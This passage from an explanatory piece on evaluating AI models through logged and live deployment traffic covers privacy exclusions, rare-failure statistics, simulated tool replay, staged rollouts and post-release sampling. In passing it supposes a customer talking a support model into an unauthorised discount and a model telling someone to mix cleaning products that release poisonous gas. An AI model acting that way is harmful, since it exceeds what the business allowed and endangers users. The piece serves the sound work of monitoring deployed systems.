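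Privacy also limits which conversations the evaluator can use. OpenAI's researchers included only users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results describe the remaining traffic, and the excluded traffic may contain different requests. Removing personal details can also add a feature that real use lacks. If the company replaces every name in its logs with "[NAME]", a note forged in the manager's name will no longer appear to come from the manager.

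Rare failures may not appear in the logs. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a log of one million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000, and recommends targeted tests for such cases.

Replaying a conversation is especially difficult when the model can take actions. Suppose the company replays a refund request from last month. The order database has changed since then and may show that the customer already has the money. Staff also can't let an untested model use the live system, because it might issue a second refund.

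In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the original session is a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different approach, which is one of the things an evaluator most wants to learn about.

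### Sampling after release

Once the model is in use, the company can draw random conversations from its customers, with live tools and tasks of any length, instead of having to imitate them. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, found that several organisations released new machine-learning models in stages and evaluated them at each stage to catch problems before they reached most customers.

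*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends such a sequence for systems that assign tasks to AI tools. The company's version would start with replayed logs. Next, the model would draft replies to live requests, but no one would send them. It would then handle low-risk requests, with people ready to take over. Finally, the company would assign customers at random to the model or to human agents. Success on low-risk requests is weak evidence of success on the others, and only the last stage tests the model on a random sample of all customers.

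Suppose the company has 60,000 conversations a month and sends a random 5% of them, or 3,000, to the model. Staff grade 600 of these at random and find 12 failures, a rate of 2% with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that about 60 of the 3,000 conversations went wrong. If the company had given the model every conversation, about 1,200 would have gone wrong.

Staff have to read the sampled conversations, or at least check the automated grader, because ordinary business statistics can miss failures. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and task completion measure whether a system serves the business that runs it, rather than whether it serves users well. These metrics may also miss failures that cost the business money, since a customer who has talked the model into a discount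 won't complain.

A large enough sample can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 sampled replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculated that they would very probably have found any kind that occurred in at least 3 replies per 100,000. The calculation assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the search never missed a kind that appeared ten or more times in the sample.

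A sample taken after release describes one version of the model over one period, so the company has to keep sampling as the model and its customers change. Sampling also finds a failure only after it has affected a customer. The company can reverse a mistaken refund, but it can't undo an injury caused by the model telling someone to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. For failures like that, the company needs evidence before release, when it has only its tests and any old messages it can replay.
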